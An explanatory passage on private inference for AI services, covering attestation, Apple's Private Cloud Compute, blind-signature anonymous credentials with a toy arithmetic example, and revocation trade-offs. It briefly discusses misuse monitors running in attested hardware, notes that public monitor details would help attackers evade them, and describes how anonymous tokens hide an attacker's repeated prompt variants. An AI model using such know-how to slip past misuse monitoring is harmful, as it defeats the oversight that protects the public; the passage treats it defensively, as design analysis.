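Even with zero retention, the developer's computers have to process a prompt to answer it. Private inference aims to keep the developer from seeing the prompt during that processing. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, and the user's program requires remote attestation before it sends anything. The arrangement that protected a developer's weights from the hospital can also protect the hospital's notes from the developer.

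Apple has run a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. By Apple's account, it works like this:

1. Apple publishes the hash of every version of the server software in a public log to which it can only add entries.
2. The phone asks a server for signed evidence of what it is running and looks for that version in the log.
3. If the version is there, the phone encrypts the request so that only that server can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
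4. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address from Apple.
5. The server answers and deletes the request.

To change the software, Apple would therefore have to list the new version in the log, where researchers could find it. Apple has also published some of the source code, let researchers run the software on their own machines and offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. These measures provide better evidence than a privacy policy, although researchers can only find flaws in what they examine.

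The user's program needs a list of the software versions it should accept. Phala, which sells private inference to developers, lets a customer's program check the hardware's signed report on the customer's own machine, according to Phala's *Private Inference*. Without a list of approved hashes from the customer, the check would show only that the hardware is genuine, not whether it is running an approved version.

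Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the companies that operate the network. Private inference also doesn't protect against a stolen password, since a thief who logs in as the nurse would get the same privacy as the nurse.

OpenAI began testing its own Private Inference with a small group of companies in November 2026 and gave no date for a wider release. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, describes a system that keeps prompts and answers encrypted outside isolated hardware whose security others can verify. A misuse monitor could run inside the same hardware. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, argues that such techniques can improve both safety and privacy. If customers could inspect the monitor's code, attestation would let them confirm that the monitor sends out only a brief warning. But a detailed public description of the monitor would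 also help attackers avoid it.

### Proving membership without giving a name

Private inference can hide a user's questions while the login still reveals their identity. OpenPCC, a proposed standard, therefore combines encrypted processing with anonymity. The Cloud Security Alliance has published an introduction to it.

An anonymous credential proves one fact about its holder, such as membership of a vetted group. An issuer can create one with a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in 1982. The issuer signs a number without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Apple uses blind signatures to check that a request comes from a genuine customer without learning which one.

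Suppose an issuer vets security testers and gives each approved tester single-use tokens for a hacking model. In this toy version, all arithmetic is mod 33. The issuer's private key is 7 and the public key is 3.

1. The tester's program picks a random serial number, 5, and a random blinding number, 2.
2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 mod 33, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer confirms that she is an approved tester and signs: 7⁷ = 28 (mod 33).
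4. Her program removes the blinding: 28 / 2 = 14.
5. It sends the serial number 5 and the signature 14 to the AI service, which checks that 14³ = 5 (mod 33).

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the service has seen 5 and 14. Comparing their records wouldn't connect the two pairs, because other serial numbers could also have produced the 7, such as 8 with a blinding number of 14. A real system uses numbers with hundreds of digits and signs a hash of the serial number, so that nobody can invent a signature and work backwards to a serial number that matches it. The service also records used serial numbers so that nobody can use a token twice.

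| | What it learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Credential issuer | Her name and documents, and when she collects tokens | Which requests she makes |
| AI service | That an approved tester sent this request, what it says and the network address it came from | Her name, unless the request or address gives it away |
| Eavesdropper on an encrypted connection | Her network address, which service she contacts, and the timing and size of the traffic | The token and the request |

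Ordinary clues can still identify her despite the mathematics. If she collects a token at 09:00 and the service receives one at 09:01, the two organisations can guess that both were hers. Collecting tokens in batches makes the timing less revealing, and a relay can hide her network address. The size of the group also limits her anonymity. In a group of 25, the largest that Anthropic's Specialized Access allows by default, one detail about a particular power company could identify her.

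### Why an anonymous credential is hard to revoke

The service can cancel the tester's access by finding her name if she has an ordinary account, but with blind signatures, neither the issuer nor the service knows which unused tokens are hers. Suppose the issuer hands out 50 tokens every Monday that expire on Sunday night. If it expels her on Tuesday, it can refuse her next batch, but she can keep using this week's tokens for five more days. It could cancel the week's signing key, but that would lock out every other tester too.

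Daily tokens would cut the delay to less than a day, but they would reduce reliability as much as a shorter licence would. The issuer would also learn which days she works.

A more elaborate credential contains a hidden number that the issuer can add to a public list of revoked numbers. For each request, the user's program produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the number is not on the list without revealing it. This makes revocation faster, but it takes more computation, and every user needs an up-to-date list.

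That works if the issuer already knows whom to expel. If the service sees a token used for an attack, it can reject that token, but it can't tell the issuer who sent it. Some designs seal the user's identity inside the credential so that two organisations can open it together. Users then have to trust those two not to open it without good reason.

This kind of anonymity also hinders the monitoring that Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule to allow. If every request arrives with an unconnected token, the service can't distinguish one attacker sending 300 versions of a prompt from 300 testers sending one each. A credential could instead give each tester a pseudonym that lasts for 30 days on that service. The service could then follow a pattern of requests and block the pseudonym without knowing the tester's name, as long as she can't get another before the 30 days end. But it would also have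 a month of her requests in one place, and their contents might identify her.
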